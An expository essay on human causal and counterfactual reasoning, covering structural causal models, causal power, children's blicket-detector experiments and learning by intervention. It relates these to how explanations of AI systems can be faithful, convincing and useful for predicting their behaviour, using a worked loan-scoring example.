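# Human causal and counterfactual reasoning as a guide to explaining AI behaviour

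## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal reasoning is how people work out what makes things happen and what would have happened if things had been different. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and since about 2000 many have described it with a mathematical tool called a causal model. Explainable AI is a younger field, whose researchers try to explain to people why an AI system produced a given output.

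In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2017) argues that explanations of AI should draw on how people explain things to one another. Miller objects that most researchers in explainable AI had relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are in a poor position to judge what helps a lay user.

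Miller draws four findings from the survey. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, so a borrower wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. They expect one or two causes and almost never the complete list, and biases affect which causes people select. They find explanations that cite causes more satisfying than ones that cite probabilities. Explaining is also a social act, and explainers fit their account to what the other person already seems to believe.

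This is a sensible place to start, but Miller also points out that people explain in order to persuade as well as to inform. A designer who mainly wants users to trust an AI system may be better served by a convincing explanation that is less likely to be true than by the true cause, even though the users want to understand the decision. So the proposal leaves open whether an explanation shaped to suit human reasoning helps people understand and predict the machine, or only satisfies them. Answering that question requires some terms, mostly from the theory of causal models.

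### A loan system as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that say how each depends on its direct causes. Suppose a bank's loan system computes a score from an applicant's income and debt, in thousands, and approves at 60. Suppose also that the bank gives a premium card to every customer who earns 40 or more. The rules are:

- score = 2 × income − debt
- approval = 1 if score ≥ 60, otherwise 0
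- card = 1 if income ≥ 40, otherwise 0

An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 4 scores 52, and the system refuses the loan.

Rules like these are structural equations. By convention, the effect goes on the left and its causes on the right. The order matters because changing someone's score by hand does not change their income, even though the first line can be rearranged as income = (score + debt) / 2. The same model can also be drawn as a graph, which leaves out the arithmetic and has an arrow from each variable to every variable that directly depends on it: income → card, income → score, debt → score, score → approval.

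Income and debt get their values from outside the model, and once those values are fixed, the equations determine all the others. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a structural causal model as having four components: background variables U, variables V inside the model, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. The distribution represents what the modeller does not know about the background variables.

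An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The modeller replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged, which removes the arrows into X on the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter normally determine the flame. A cook who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of both, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame. Any suitable outside process counts as an intervention, whether or not a person carries it out.

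### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into a hierarchy, often called the ladder of causation. The lowest rung covers what to expect if we see X, the middle rung covers what will happen if we do X, and the top rung covers what would have happened if X had been different.

The premium card shows the gap between seeing and doing. Imagine that half of all applicants earn 45 and half earn 25, and that everyone owes 10. The high earners score 80 and the low earners 40, so the bank approves exactly half of the applications. Every high earner holds a card and no low earner does. A clerk who notices a card can therefore expect an approval with certainty:

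P(approval = 1 | card = 1) = 1

Now the branch manager mails a card to everyone. The card does not appear in the equation for the score, so the scores stay at 80 and 40, and the bank still approves half:

P(approval = 1 | do(card = 1)) = 0.5

Cardholders are approved more often because income causes both the card and the approval, so giving someone the card would not improve their chance of approval. *Causal Models and Cognitive Development* (Gopnik, 2021) makes the same point with nicotine stains. Yellow fingers are a sign of a higher risk of lung cancer, but giving up smoking lowers that risk and washing the fingers does not.

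Confusing observation with intervention can make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug looks beneficial because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease show, and those people tend to survive anyway.

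The top rung concerns particular cases that have already happened, such as whether the bank would have approved the applicant who scored 52 if their income had been 32. In general, experiments cannot answer such questions. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, proves this with a guessing game. A player who calls a fair coin correctly wins a dollar and otherwise loses one. Experiments would show that calling heads and calling tails each win half the time. But a player who has just won knows that the other call would have lost.

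Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one rung of the causal ladder almost never suffice to answer questions on a higher one. In their medical example, about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. They could compute that figure only because they had specified the whole model. No trial could measure it, because nobody can observe what would have happened to those same patients with the drug.

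Counterfactuals are easier to test on machines than on patients. Anyone with access to the loan system can submit the same application again with 32 in the income field. An experimenter can also rerun a neural network with a changed input, as long as any random element is held fixed between the two runs. Someone who has only a log of past decisions cannot do this. In the imagined population, the card and the high income always occur together, so an outsider could not tell from any amount of logged data which of them the system uses.

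### How to compute a counterfactual

A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, treats "had X been x" as an instruction to make the smallest change to the model that sets X to x, and gives a three-step procedure. All three steps are needed when, for example, the refusal letter lists the applicant's income of 28 and score of 52 but omits the debt.

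1. *Infer the unobserved facts of the case.* Since 52 = 2 × 28 − debt, the debt must be 4. Pearl calls this step abduction.
2. *Make the change.* Set income to 32 and leave the debt and the scoring rule as they were. Pearl calls this action.
3. *Recompute.* The score is 2 × 32 − 4 = 60, and the system approves. Pearl calls this prediction.

Someone who skipped the first step and assumed a typical debt of 10 would calculate a score of 54 and wrongly conclude that the higher income would not have helped. When the evidence does not determine the hidden facts, the first step gives probabilities for them, so the answer is also a probability.

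In these steps, a change affects only what lies downstream of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a barn where a small fire starts, the sprinklers come on and the barn survives. Someone who merely heard that the sprinklers stayed off might conclude that there had been no fire. But to work out whether the barn would have burned down if the sprinklers had failed, one has to keep the fire and switch off the sprinklers. According to the encyclopedia, people do reason this way about such cases. Many psychologists think they do it by counterfactual simulation, in which they run a mental model of the event with one thing changed and see whether the outcome changes.

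It is less certain how closely human thinking follows the three steps. Pearl says the evidence that people reason as the theory describes is mixed, and according to the encyclopedia, people make errors about physical events that seem hard to reconcile with mental simulation. For now it is safer to treat the procedure as a standard for correct answers that psychologists can compare with what people do.

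### What makes something an explanation

Knowing what causes what is not yet having an explanation. The philosopher James Woodward has an influential account of the difference. In the version by Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, an explanation states some facts and a general relationship from which the outcome follows. For the loan:

- income = 28, debt = 4
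- score = 2 × income − debt
- therefore score = 52

The relationship also has to keep holding under at least some interventions on the facts. People can then use it to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". If the debt had been zero, the score would have been 56, which is still too low. If the income had been 32, the application would have been approved. AI researchers call the second statement a counterfactual explanation, because it names a change to the input that would have changed the decision, and they have developed ways to search for good ones.

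The relationship need not be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of an equation for a plant's height, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of water and another for each unit of fertilizer. It has nearly the same form as the loan score. The equation fails if someone pours all the water on the plant on the last day of the season, but Hitchcock and Woodward still count it as an explanation, though a shallow one. An explanation is deeper when its relationship holds over a wider range of changes, especially when it includes as a variable something that other explanations took for granted. If the bank raises its bar from 60 to 65 in bad years, an account that includes the bar as a variable explains more than one that treats 60 as given.

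Woodward's test also excludes irrelevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* repeats the well-known example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have got pregnant without them either. The premium card fails the test for the same reason.

Critics of Woodward argue that his account always favours the most detailed explanation, because that explanation answers the most what-if questions. Woodward has replied to them, but the objection matters for AI. If it is right, the best explanation of a neural network is the full list of its internal numbers, which answers every what-if question in principle but which nobody can use. Some allowance for what people can understand would have to come from elsewhere, and Miller's proposal can help supply it.

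A causal claim can be true of a system in general but false of a particular event. "Debt lowers the score" is true of this system, but "the debt caused this refusal" is false by the counterfactual test, because with no debt at all the applicant would still have scored only 56, below the bar of 60. Philosophers call claims about one event singular or token claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, they still doubt, after decades of debate, that any simple counterfactual test gets all of these claims right. People also choose among the causes that pass the test. The low income and the bar both made a difference here, yet most people would mention only the income.

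Explaining a machine also involves choosing a level. An explanation can describe how outputs depend on inputs, as the scoring rule does, or it can describe the internal parts. One bank's program might double the income and subtract the debt, while another's looks the answer up in an enormous table. Both would make the same decisions, and every what-if question about income and debt would have the same answer for both, but altering a single entry in the table would change only one applicant's result. An explanation can also cite goals, for example that the system turns down risky borrowers to avoid losses. A formula's goal plainly belongs to the bank that wrote it, but when an AI system plans and acts over many steps, it is much less obvious whose goal it is, or whether there is one.

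### Convincing, faithful, and good for prediction

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the machine's behaviour, and convincing if people find it satisfying, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction for language software, using "plausible" for convincing, and criticised many researchers for blurring it. They consider a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, which is in tension with Miller's remark about persuasion.

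Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Improvements in users' work don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the parts of a text it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

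A prediction test measures, more specifically, whether the explanation helps a person predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. When those inputs are altered versions of the one explained, this is called counterfactual simulatability. It is close to an experimental version of Woodward's what-if questions.

How much such a test can show depends on the choice of inputs. The explanation "the system approves people who hold the premium card" correctly predicts every decision in the imagined population, but it is wrong about the system. The mistake becomes visible when someone gives a card to a low earner and the system still refuses them, or when a person with an income of 32 and a debt of 4 gets the loan without a card. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers should check the counterfactual predictions of an explanation of a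 neural network against the model under intervention, using a check that the explanation could fail.

Even a perfect result would not establish how the internal parts work, as the example of the program with the enormous table shows. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models which make the same predictions also reason in the same way. They regard complete faithfulness as unattainable because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem because researchers rely on indirect measures whose results can vary across tasks and models.

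### Whether a neural network suits human reasoning at all

The loan system is an easy case because it has two inputs that matter, and a borrower knows what both mean. A neural network may work in a way that human reasoning is not suited to.

Causal models do apply to neural networks. In the usual design, a network computes each internal value from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which makes it a system of structural equations. An engineer can overwrite any of those values, so do(X = x) has an exact meaning inside the network. But a large network has billions of adjustable numbers, and none of them is labelled with a concept like "income". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that make a causal difference to what a network computes but that no human could ever understand. A network may use such concepts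 alongside others that people share or could learn. If the alien concepts are numerous or important, they limit what any explanation can achieve. The paper calls the opposing conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand all of a network's behaviour, and weaker forms hold that they can understand most of it.

Nobody has established either view. Human reasoning has limits too, and psychologists do not know how mental simulation could scale up to something as complicated as an economy. So an explanation could have every feature Miller's findings support, with a contrast and one or two causes in plain words, even if those causes correspond to nothing inside the network. It might still be useful. The plant equation doesn't describe cells, but it predicts height well enough under ordinary watering. A simple explanation of a network could also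 predict well enough over some range of inputs, and we can learn how wide that range is only by changing things and checking whether the predictions hold.

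## Learning what causes what by watching

People often can't change things and check, but they form beliefs about causes anyway. A borrower hears which neighbours got a loan, and a chatbot user sees a few dozen answers. Psychologists have mostly studied this kind of learning with a very simple problem involving one possible cause and one effect, each either present or absent, and a record of how often they occur together.

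### Two measures of strength

Suppose a laboratory injects 20 mice with a chemical and leaves 20 others alone. A certain gene then becomes active in 15 of the injected mice and in 10 of the others. The plainest measure of the chemical's influence is the difference between the two rates, which psychologists call ΔP. With c for the cause and e for the effect:

ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | not c) = 15/20 − 10/20 = 0.25

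The psychologist Patricia Cheng objected that ΔP only measures how far two things vary together. To judge by the untreated group, about 10 of the injected mice would have had an active gene anyway. The chemical could make a difference only to the other 10, and it seems to have done so in 5 of them. Cheng's measure, causal power, takes account of this by dividing ΔP by the share of cases in which the cause had room to act:

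power = ΔP / (1 − P(e | not c)) = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5

This number is the counterfactual probability that a mouse whose gene is inactive would have an active one if someone injected it. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) shows how far the two measures can diverge. If a chemical raises the number of mice with an active gene from 30 in 60 to 36 in 60, ΔP is 0.1 and power is 0.2. If another raises it from 54 in 60 to 60 in 60, ΔP is still 0.1 but power is 1, because the chemical activated the gene in every mouse where it would otherwise have been inactive.

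Causal power is correct only if the cause raises the chance of the effect, works independently of the other causes, and shares no hidden cause with the effect. The bank's premium card violates the last assumption. Before the manager's mailing, every cardholder got a loan and nobody else did, so ΔP and power both equal 1, the highest possible value, even though the card has no effect on who gets a loan.

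People's ratings follow neither measure closely. In one set of experiments that Griffiths and Tenenbaum reanalysed, volunteers who saw the same ΔP gave higher ratings when the effect was already common without the cause, as causal power predicts. In another set, ratings changed with ΔP even though causal power stayed the same. Neither measure explains why people gave higher ratings when the effect occurred in 8 of 8 cases both with and without the cause than when it occurred in 0 of 8 both with and without it, even though the cause made no difference in either record.

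### Whether there is a link at all

Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain this by proposing that people often seem to be judging whether a link exists at all, whereas ΔP and power estimate the strength of a link on the assumption that it exists.

To capture that judgement, Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare two causal models. In one, only unnamed background causes produce the effect. In the other, the candidate cause can produce it too. Causal support is the logarithm of how much better the model with the link predicts the record:

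support = log [ P(record | link) / P(record | no link) ]

Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so each probability is an average over all the strengths the causes might have. The table shows the results for the mice, for smaller and larger versions of the same experiment, and for a historical case. The calculations assume that every strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The last column gives the ratio inside the brackets.

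| Effect with the cause | Effect without it | ΔP | Power | Ratio, link to no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 2.5 |
| 75 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 270 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 of 9 | 0.22 | 1 | about 2.6 |

The first three rows have the same causal strength but very different evidence. The last row comes from James Currie, an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon whom Griffiths and Tenenbaum quote. When sixteen people caught a fever, Currie doused seven of them with cold water. All seven recovered, while two of the other nine died. The treatment's causal power is at its maximum, yet these data support a causal link only slightly more than the data from the 40 mice do. Currie later treated hundreds of patients this way.

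Causal support also accounts for the odd result with equal rates. If the effect occurs in 8 of 8 cases both with and without the cause, the cause has no room to raise the rate, so the cases are uninformative. If the effect occurs in 0 of 8 cases both with and without the cause, the cause was present eight times and never produced the effect, which is evidence against a link. Causal support correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings in that experiment, compared with 0.89 for ΔP and 0.88 for power.

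Lu and colleagues (2008) found that human judgements about whether a link exists depend more on causal power, and less on sample size, than such a model predicts. The model fit better when they added a general expectation that causes are few and strong. The wording of the question also matters. When experimenters ask what would happen to a mouse that doesn't yet have an active gene, people's answers move closer to causal power.

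### What watching cannot settle

A larger sample gives better evidence of a link, but no amount of watching can tell some structures apart. For example, the loan system's records include income, score and approval, whose true structure is a chain.

income → score → approval

An analyst who did not know what the columns meant might propose instead that the score is a common cause of the other two.

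income ← score → approval

Both structures imply that income and approval go together across all applicants. Both also imply that, among applicants with the same score, knowing someone's income doesn't help to predict the decision. This follows from the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption about causal models: once we know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables that can tell us more about it are its own effects. Under that condition, the probability of any record is a product with one factor for each variable:

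- chain: P(income) × P(score | income) × P(approval | score)
- common cause: P(score) × P(income | score) × P(approval | score)

In each line, the first two factors multiply to the probability of that income and that score occurring together, so the common-cause model can reproduce exactly any pattern the chain produces. People reject the common-cause model at once because they know, from outside the data, that income comes before the score. Without that knowledge, someone would have to change a score by hand and see whether the income changed.

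Some causal structures do produce a distinctive pattern in the data. Income and debt both affect the score. If they are unrelated among applicants in general, they are still tightly related among applicants who score exactly 60, because debt must then equal 2 × income − 60. Neither a chain nor a common cause creates a relationship in this way. *A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) describes algorithms that use such patterns to work out the direction of some arrows, and sometimes to detect an unrecorded common cause. The algorithms also assume faithfulness, meaning that causal influences do not happen to cancel out. For example, if a party made a guest drowsy by one route and wakeful by another, and the two effects balanced exactly, the data would show no connection between parties and drowsiness.

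### Children and the blicket detector

Gopnik and colleagues propose that these models describe how young children learn. In their account, a child builds a causal map, which resembles an animal's mental map of a maze. The child can use it to work out what an action would do without having performed it or seen anyone else perform it, just as the animal can use its map to take a route it has never tried.

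They tested this with the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. (In fact a hidden assistant controls the box.) In the "one-cause" task, three- and four-year-olds watched this sequence:

1. Block A goes on alone, and the box lights up.
2. Block B goes on alone, and nothing happens.
3. Both blocks go on together, twice, and the box lights up each time.

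The children were asked about each block in turn, and 96% called A a blicket, while 41% called B one. The box had lit up on two of the three occasions when B was on it, so children who only counted might have accepted B. In a comparison task, the box again lit up two of the three times B was on it, but B was alone each time, and 81.5% of the children called it a blicket. The children were therefore taking into account whether A was on the box too.

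The children could also act on what they had learned. In another version, the experimenter put B on the box and nothing happened. The experimenter then put A on the box, which started the music, and put B back beside A while the music played. When the experimenter asked, "Can you make it stop?", 75% of the children removed only A, although no child had seen the music stop when a block came off.

In one experiment, children saw blocks A and B set off the box together twice, and then saw A tried alone. Every child said B was a blicket when A failed alone, but only 31% did when A worked alone, so a trial without B changed their opinion of B. The classic associative theory, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, cannot produce this result because it adjusts a cue's strength only when the cue is present, though later versions of the rule can.

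In all of these tasks, the children watched an experimenter intervene by choosing which block to put on the box, so they had little reason to suspect a hidden common cause. In a log of loan decisions, no experimenter has chosen the inputs, so a hidden common cause could still explain the pattern.

### Deciding from a few cases

Children can decide what causes what from four or five trials, far too few for a statistical test, because they bring beliefs to the task. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues describe an experiment that varied one such belief. Some four-year-olds first learned that 2 of the 12 blocks in a box were blickets, and others learned that 10 were. Both groups then saw blocks A and B set off the detector together and A set it off alone, which leaves open whether B is a blicket. The children who thought blickets were common tended to say that B was one,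 and those who thought they were rare tended to say it was not.

Let ρ be the share of blocks that are blickets, and suppose the box responds if and only if at least one blicket is on it. When A and B set it off together, the probability that B is a blicket rises from ρ to 1/(2 − ρ). If one block in six is a blicket, it rises from 0.17 to 0.55. If A then sets off the box alone, A must be a blicket and would have set off the box in the earlier trials whatever B was. Those trials therefore give no evidence about B, and the probability that B is a blicket falls back to 0.17.

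Griffiths and colleagues tested the model's predictions on 60 college students, with pencils in place of blocks and a disguised coffee maker as the detector. The students' average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions, even though the researchers had adjusted nothing to improve the fit. The correlation for causal power was only 0.33, because that measure doesn't account for how common the special pencils are.

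People's beliefs about how a mechanism works matter as much. Seeing a light come on after one flick of a switch is enough to convince most people that the two are linked. Seeing a headache go away after one tablet should not be enough, because headaches also go away by themselves and drugs don't always work. In *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009) warn that someone with the wrong theory of how a kind of system works can reason correctly from a lot of evidence and still end up with false beliefs.

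### When adults succeed and when they fail

By 2012 many psychologists had concluded that adults are poor at working out causal structure from observation alone. In a 2003 study, participants had trouble telling a common cause from a common effect when the links were unreliable. In a 2006 study, few people could work out how the populations of five species affected one another, even after being told explicitly how to do it.

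In *Learning Deterministic Causal Networks from Observational Data*, Deverett and Kemp (2012) found conditions under which people do well. They showed 36 participants sets of detectors for a rare particle, with hidden links between them. Participants saw which detectors were active on each occasion and then drew the links. For every three-detector problem, the most common drawing was consistent with the data. All 36 identified both the common cause and the common effect, the two structures that people had found difficult in the 2003 study. Most also solved the five-part structures from the 2006 study.

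Two assumptions made the problem easier, and the instructions made both clear. Every link always worked, so an active detector activated everything it pointed to. And each occasion had a single root cause, because only one detector ever went off by itself. Under these assumptions even a chain and a common cause leave different traces:

- A → B → C produces the patterns ABC, BC and C.
- A ← B → C produces the patterns ABC, A and C.

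B and C can be active without A only in the chain. If the links were unreliable, either structure could produce any of these patterns, so no single observation would tell the two apart. Even with reliable links, some ambiguity remains, because adding a direct link from A to C would not change the patterns the chain produces.

Deverett and Kemp caution that people reasoned well after being told how the system worked, which does not mean that they assume such things unprompted. Reliable links may not fully explain their success, because the 2006 study also used them. The particle story may also have been easier to understand than the species one, and participants had 32 rounds of practice before the five-part problems.

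An AI system usually meets neither condition, because many features of an input contribute to the output at the same time, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked twice. People who watch an AI system are therefore in a position closer to that of the participants who struggled.

### Watching an AI

People who watch an AI want to predict, from a few outputs, what it will do with other inputs. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these predictions. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

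For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, no one revised their estimates. When people did, their revisions followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. For example, they might expect a model that handles college physics to manage elementary maths, but draw no conclusion about how it would do on Japanese literature.

These expectations matter because people use them to decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is the better model on any fixed test. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics. If that user's questions divide evenly among the three subjects, the model gets a third of them wrong. The user of the simpler model sticks to arithmetic and gets no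 errors.

Something like this appeared in their data. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes mattered little. But when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a short interaction left people overconfident. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones fail. But the mechanism requires only that a model fail where people don't expect it to, whatever its error rate.

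### Expectations borrowed from humans

People seem to base many of their expectations about AI on what they know of other people. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) draws on a psychological account in which people make guesses about an unfamiliar agent from their knowledge of humans, because that knowledge is the most readily available. It argues that experts, like lay users, tend to do this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people also act on suggestions from AI systems and judge those suggestions much as they would a person's.

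*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested in a laboratory experiment whether this leads to wrong predictions. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, when it acted on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to the model's actual average choice, so they overestimated how much the model would choose as people do. This is direct evidence that human-based expectations can mislead, but it covers only one model and a particular set of choices, and a newer model's choices might be closer to people's or further away.

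In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants watched less than five minutes of video about language models before rating what such models are like. Videos that presented the models as companions changed which mental capacities participants attributed to them, even though participants had learned nothing new about how any model behaved. The videos therefore changed the beliefs participants would use to interpret a model's behaviour.

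Borrowing beliefs from what we know about humans is still a reasonable way to start. A person who can solve hard equations can nearly always solve easy ones, and for many tasks the same holds for a language model. But users then rely on the borrowed belief in every case that the evidence leaves open, just as the children relied on their belief about how common blickets are. With an AI system, the evidence leaves most cases open, and a user who sees only successes may never find out that the belief was wrong.

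An explanation therefore has to supply what a list of examples leaves out. It should describe where the system departs from what a person would do, since users will otherwise expect it to act like one. It should also indicate how reliable the behaviour is, because one success is much stronger evidence about a light switch than about a headache tablet. Such information may change what users believe about the world as well as about the system. When two accounts fit everything the user has seen, as the premium card and the high income both fit the bank's past decisions, the explanation has to distinguish between them.

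## Learning what causes what by experiment

A clerk who can overwrite a loan applicant's score can find out in one try whether income affects the score or the score affects income, which no log of loan decisions could show. Suppose the system refuses an applicant with an income of 28 and a score of 52, and the clerk changes the score to 70. If income affects the score and the score affects approval, the system now approves the loan and the income stays at 28. If the score were a common cause of income and approval, the income would change as well. Overwriting the score cuts it off from its usual causes, so whatever changes as a result must be one of its effects.

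Some pairs of structures need a more careful test. Suppose the clerk suspects that the system also looks at income directly, as well as through the score:

- income → score → approval
- income → score → approval, plus income → approval

The clerk learns very little by raising the income, because the score rises too and the approval follows either way. To test for a direct link, the clerk has to raise the income while keeping the score at 52 and see whether approval still follows. *Conservative Forgetful Scholars* (Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink, 2015) points out that changing one variable at a time separates these two structures only by luck, when the middle link happens to fail and the direct one still works. Scientists hold other factors constant for the same reason.

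### What adults gain from intervening

*Learning Causal Structure* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2002) compared learning by watching with learning by experiment. Thirty-three students each studied two systems with the same hidden structure but different cover stories, one about a rocket and one about a perfume. In the rocket version, a high temperature produced high pressure 80% of the time, and high pressure produced a launch 80% of the time. Neither effect occurred without its cause. For one system the students watched 50 test runs, and for the other they ran 50 tests themselves, setting either the temperature or the pressure each time. They then chose among five causal models.

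After watching, the students overwhelmingly chose a model in which temperature and pressure were independent causes of the launch, even though the pressure had never been high when the temperature was low. After experimenting, they chose the correct chain more often than any other model, but their answers did not differ significantly from an even spread across the five models. In a chain, the temperature makes no difference to the chance of a launch once the pressure is known. The benefit of experimenting was clearer on this point, with 19 of the 33 students giving answers consistent with it after experimenting, compared with 8 after watching.

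Steyvers and colleagues (2003) found that people could identify some causal structures by watching and did substantially better once they saw the results of their own interventions, even though they could intervene on only one variable in each system. Lagnado and Sloman (2004) found evidence that timing helps explain the advantage. People treat whatever changes just after they act as an effect of what they did. A tool that lets someone edit an AI system's input and see the new output at once provides the same timing cue.

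### Preschoolers and the gear toy

Children can learn from interventions well before anyone teaches them to design an experiment. In *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007) used a toy with a switch and two interlocking gears, A and B. Both gears spin when the switch is on, which could mean that A drives B, B drives A, the switch turns each one separately, or they turn only as a pair. When the experimenter removed A and flipped the switch, B stayed still. When A was back on and B was removed, A spun alone, so A drives B.

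The children saw three pictures of how the toy might work and picked one. In each of three groups, between 55% and 60% chose correctly on both trials, whereas guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. Another group saw the gears behave the same way but could not see the switch. Those children performed at chance, as they should have, since a gear might have been still only because the switch was off.

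In a further experiment, 40 children played with the toy as they liked. Of the 12 who played alone, half happened to test each gear by itself, and children who played in pairs did so more often. But of the 18 children who produced full evidence that one gear drove the other, only 7 chose the correct picture, and 10 said that each gear turned by itself. The gears looked identical in this experiment, which may have made the symmetrical answer more attractive.

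Children also give a lot of weight to their own tests. *Young children infer causal strength from probabilities and interventions* (Kushnir and Gopnik, 2005) reports an experiment with 19 four-year-olds in which block A set off a music box on two of three tries and block B on one of three. When the experimenter made all the tries, 63% of the children picked A as the better block. When the children made the last try with each block themselves, and only B worked for them, 21% picked A, even though each block's total was the same.

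In a second experiment, the experimenter flipped another switch that activated the box just as the child put B on it. Most children then went back to preferring A. Kushnir and Gopnik suggest that children trust their own actions because they think hidden causes are less likely to interfere with them. That assumption is sensible, but a single try is still only one piece of evidence. Someone who sees a chatbot fail on their own question may similarly give that failure more weight than a long record of successes.

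### The ideal experimenter

An ideal experimenter would work out in advance how much each possible test should reduce their uncertainty about the structure, and then run the best one. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

The sum runs over every candidate graph m. Two equally likely graphs give one bit of uncertainty, and certainty gives zero. The value of a test is the expected drop in entropy, averaged over the outcomes d that the test might have:

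value of test = H(before) − Σ P(d | test) × H(after d)

Take the chain A → B → C and the same chain with an extra link A → C, and suppose both are equally likely. Suppose also that an active cause has an 80% chance of switching on its effect, and that any component has a 10% chance of coming on by itself. A component with k active causes then comes on with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2ᵏ. Three possible tests have these values:

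| Test | Chance that C is on in the plain chain | Chance with the extra link | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A on, hold B off | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.42 bits |
| Switch A on, leave B free | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.11 bits |
| Switch C on | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The controlled test is almost four times as useful as switching on A alone. If the links were perfectly reliable and nothing came on by itself, the controlled test would settle the question and switching on A alone would be useless.

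This calculation is short only because it compares two graphs. Three variables allow 25 possible graphs without loops, four allow 543, and five allow 29,281. A test can leave each variable free or fix it on or off, so there are 27, 81 and 243 possible tests respectively. Since a fixed variable has two settings and a free one has two outcomes, n variables allow 4ⁿ combinations of a test with its outcome. For five variables, the experimenter needs the probability of each of 1,024 combinations under every graph. Choosing a single test therefore requires almost 30 million probabilities, even when looking only one test ahead, and the experimenter would have to reconsider them after seeing the result.

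Nobody can do this in their head even with five variables, and AI systems have far more. People must be using shortcuts, which work moderately well. In the 2015 experiment, which used the same probabilities as the table, the first group of 79 people chose tests that were on average 2.8 times as informative as random ones and half as informative as the best available.

### One hypothesis, changed a piece at a time

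Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, in *Formalizing Neurath’s Ship* (2017), propose that people get by with a single hypothesis that they keep repairing. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. In the model, a learner goes through these steps:

1. *Keep one graph in mind.* The learner also remembers the test results that have come in since the graph last changed.
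2. *Reconsider one link.* After a new result, the learner picks two variables and asks whether the arrow between them should point forward, point backward or not exist. The rest of the graph stays as it is.
3. *Choose an option.* The better an option explains the remembered results, given the rest of the graph, the more likely the learner is to choose it.
4. *Repeat a few times and stop.* The number of links the learner reconsiders varies from one occasion to the next.
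5. *Forget.* If the graph has changed, the learner discards the remembered results and starts collecting again. The old evidence survives only through its influence on the graph.

The third step has an adjustable strength, ω:

P(option) ∝ P(option | rest of graph, remembered results)^ω

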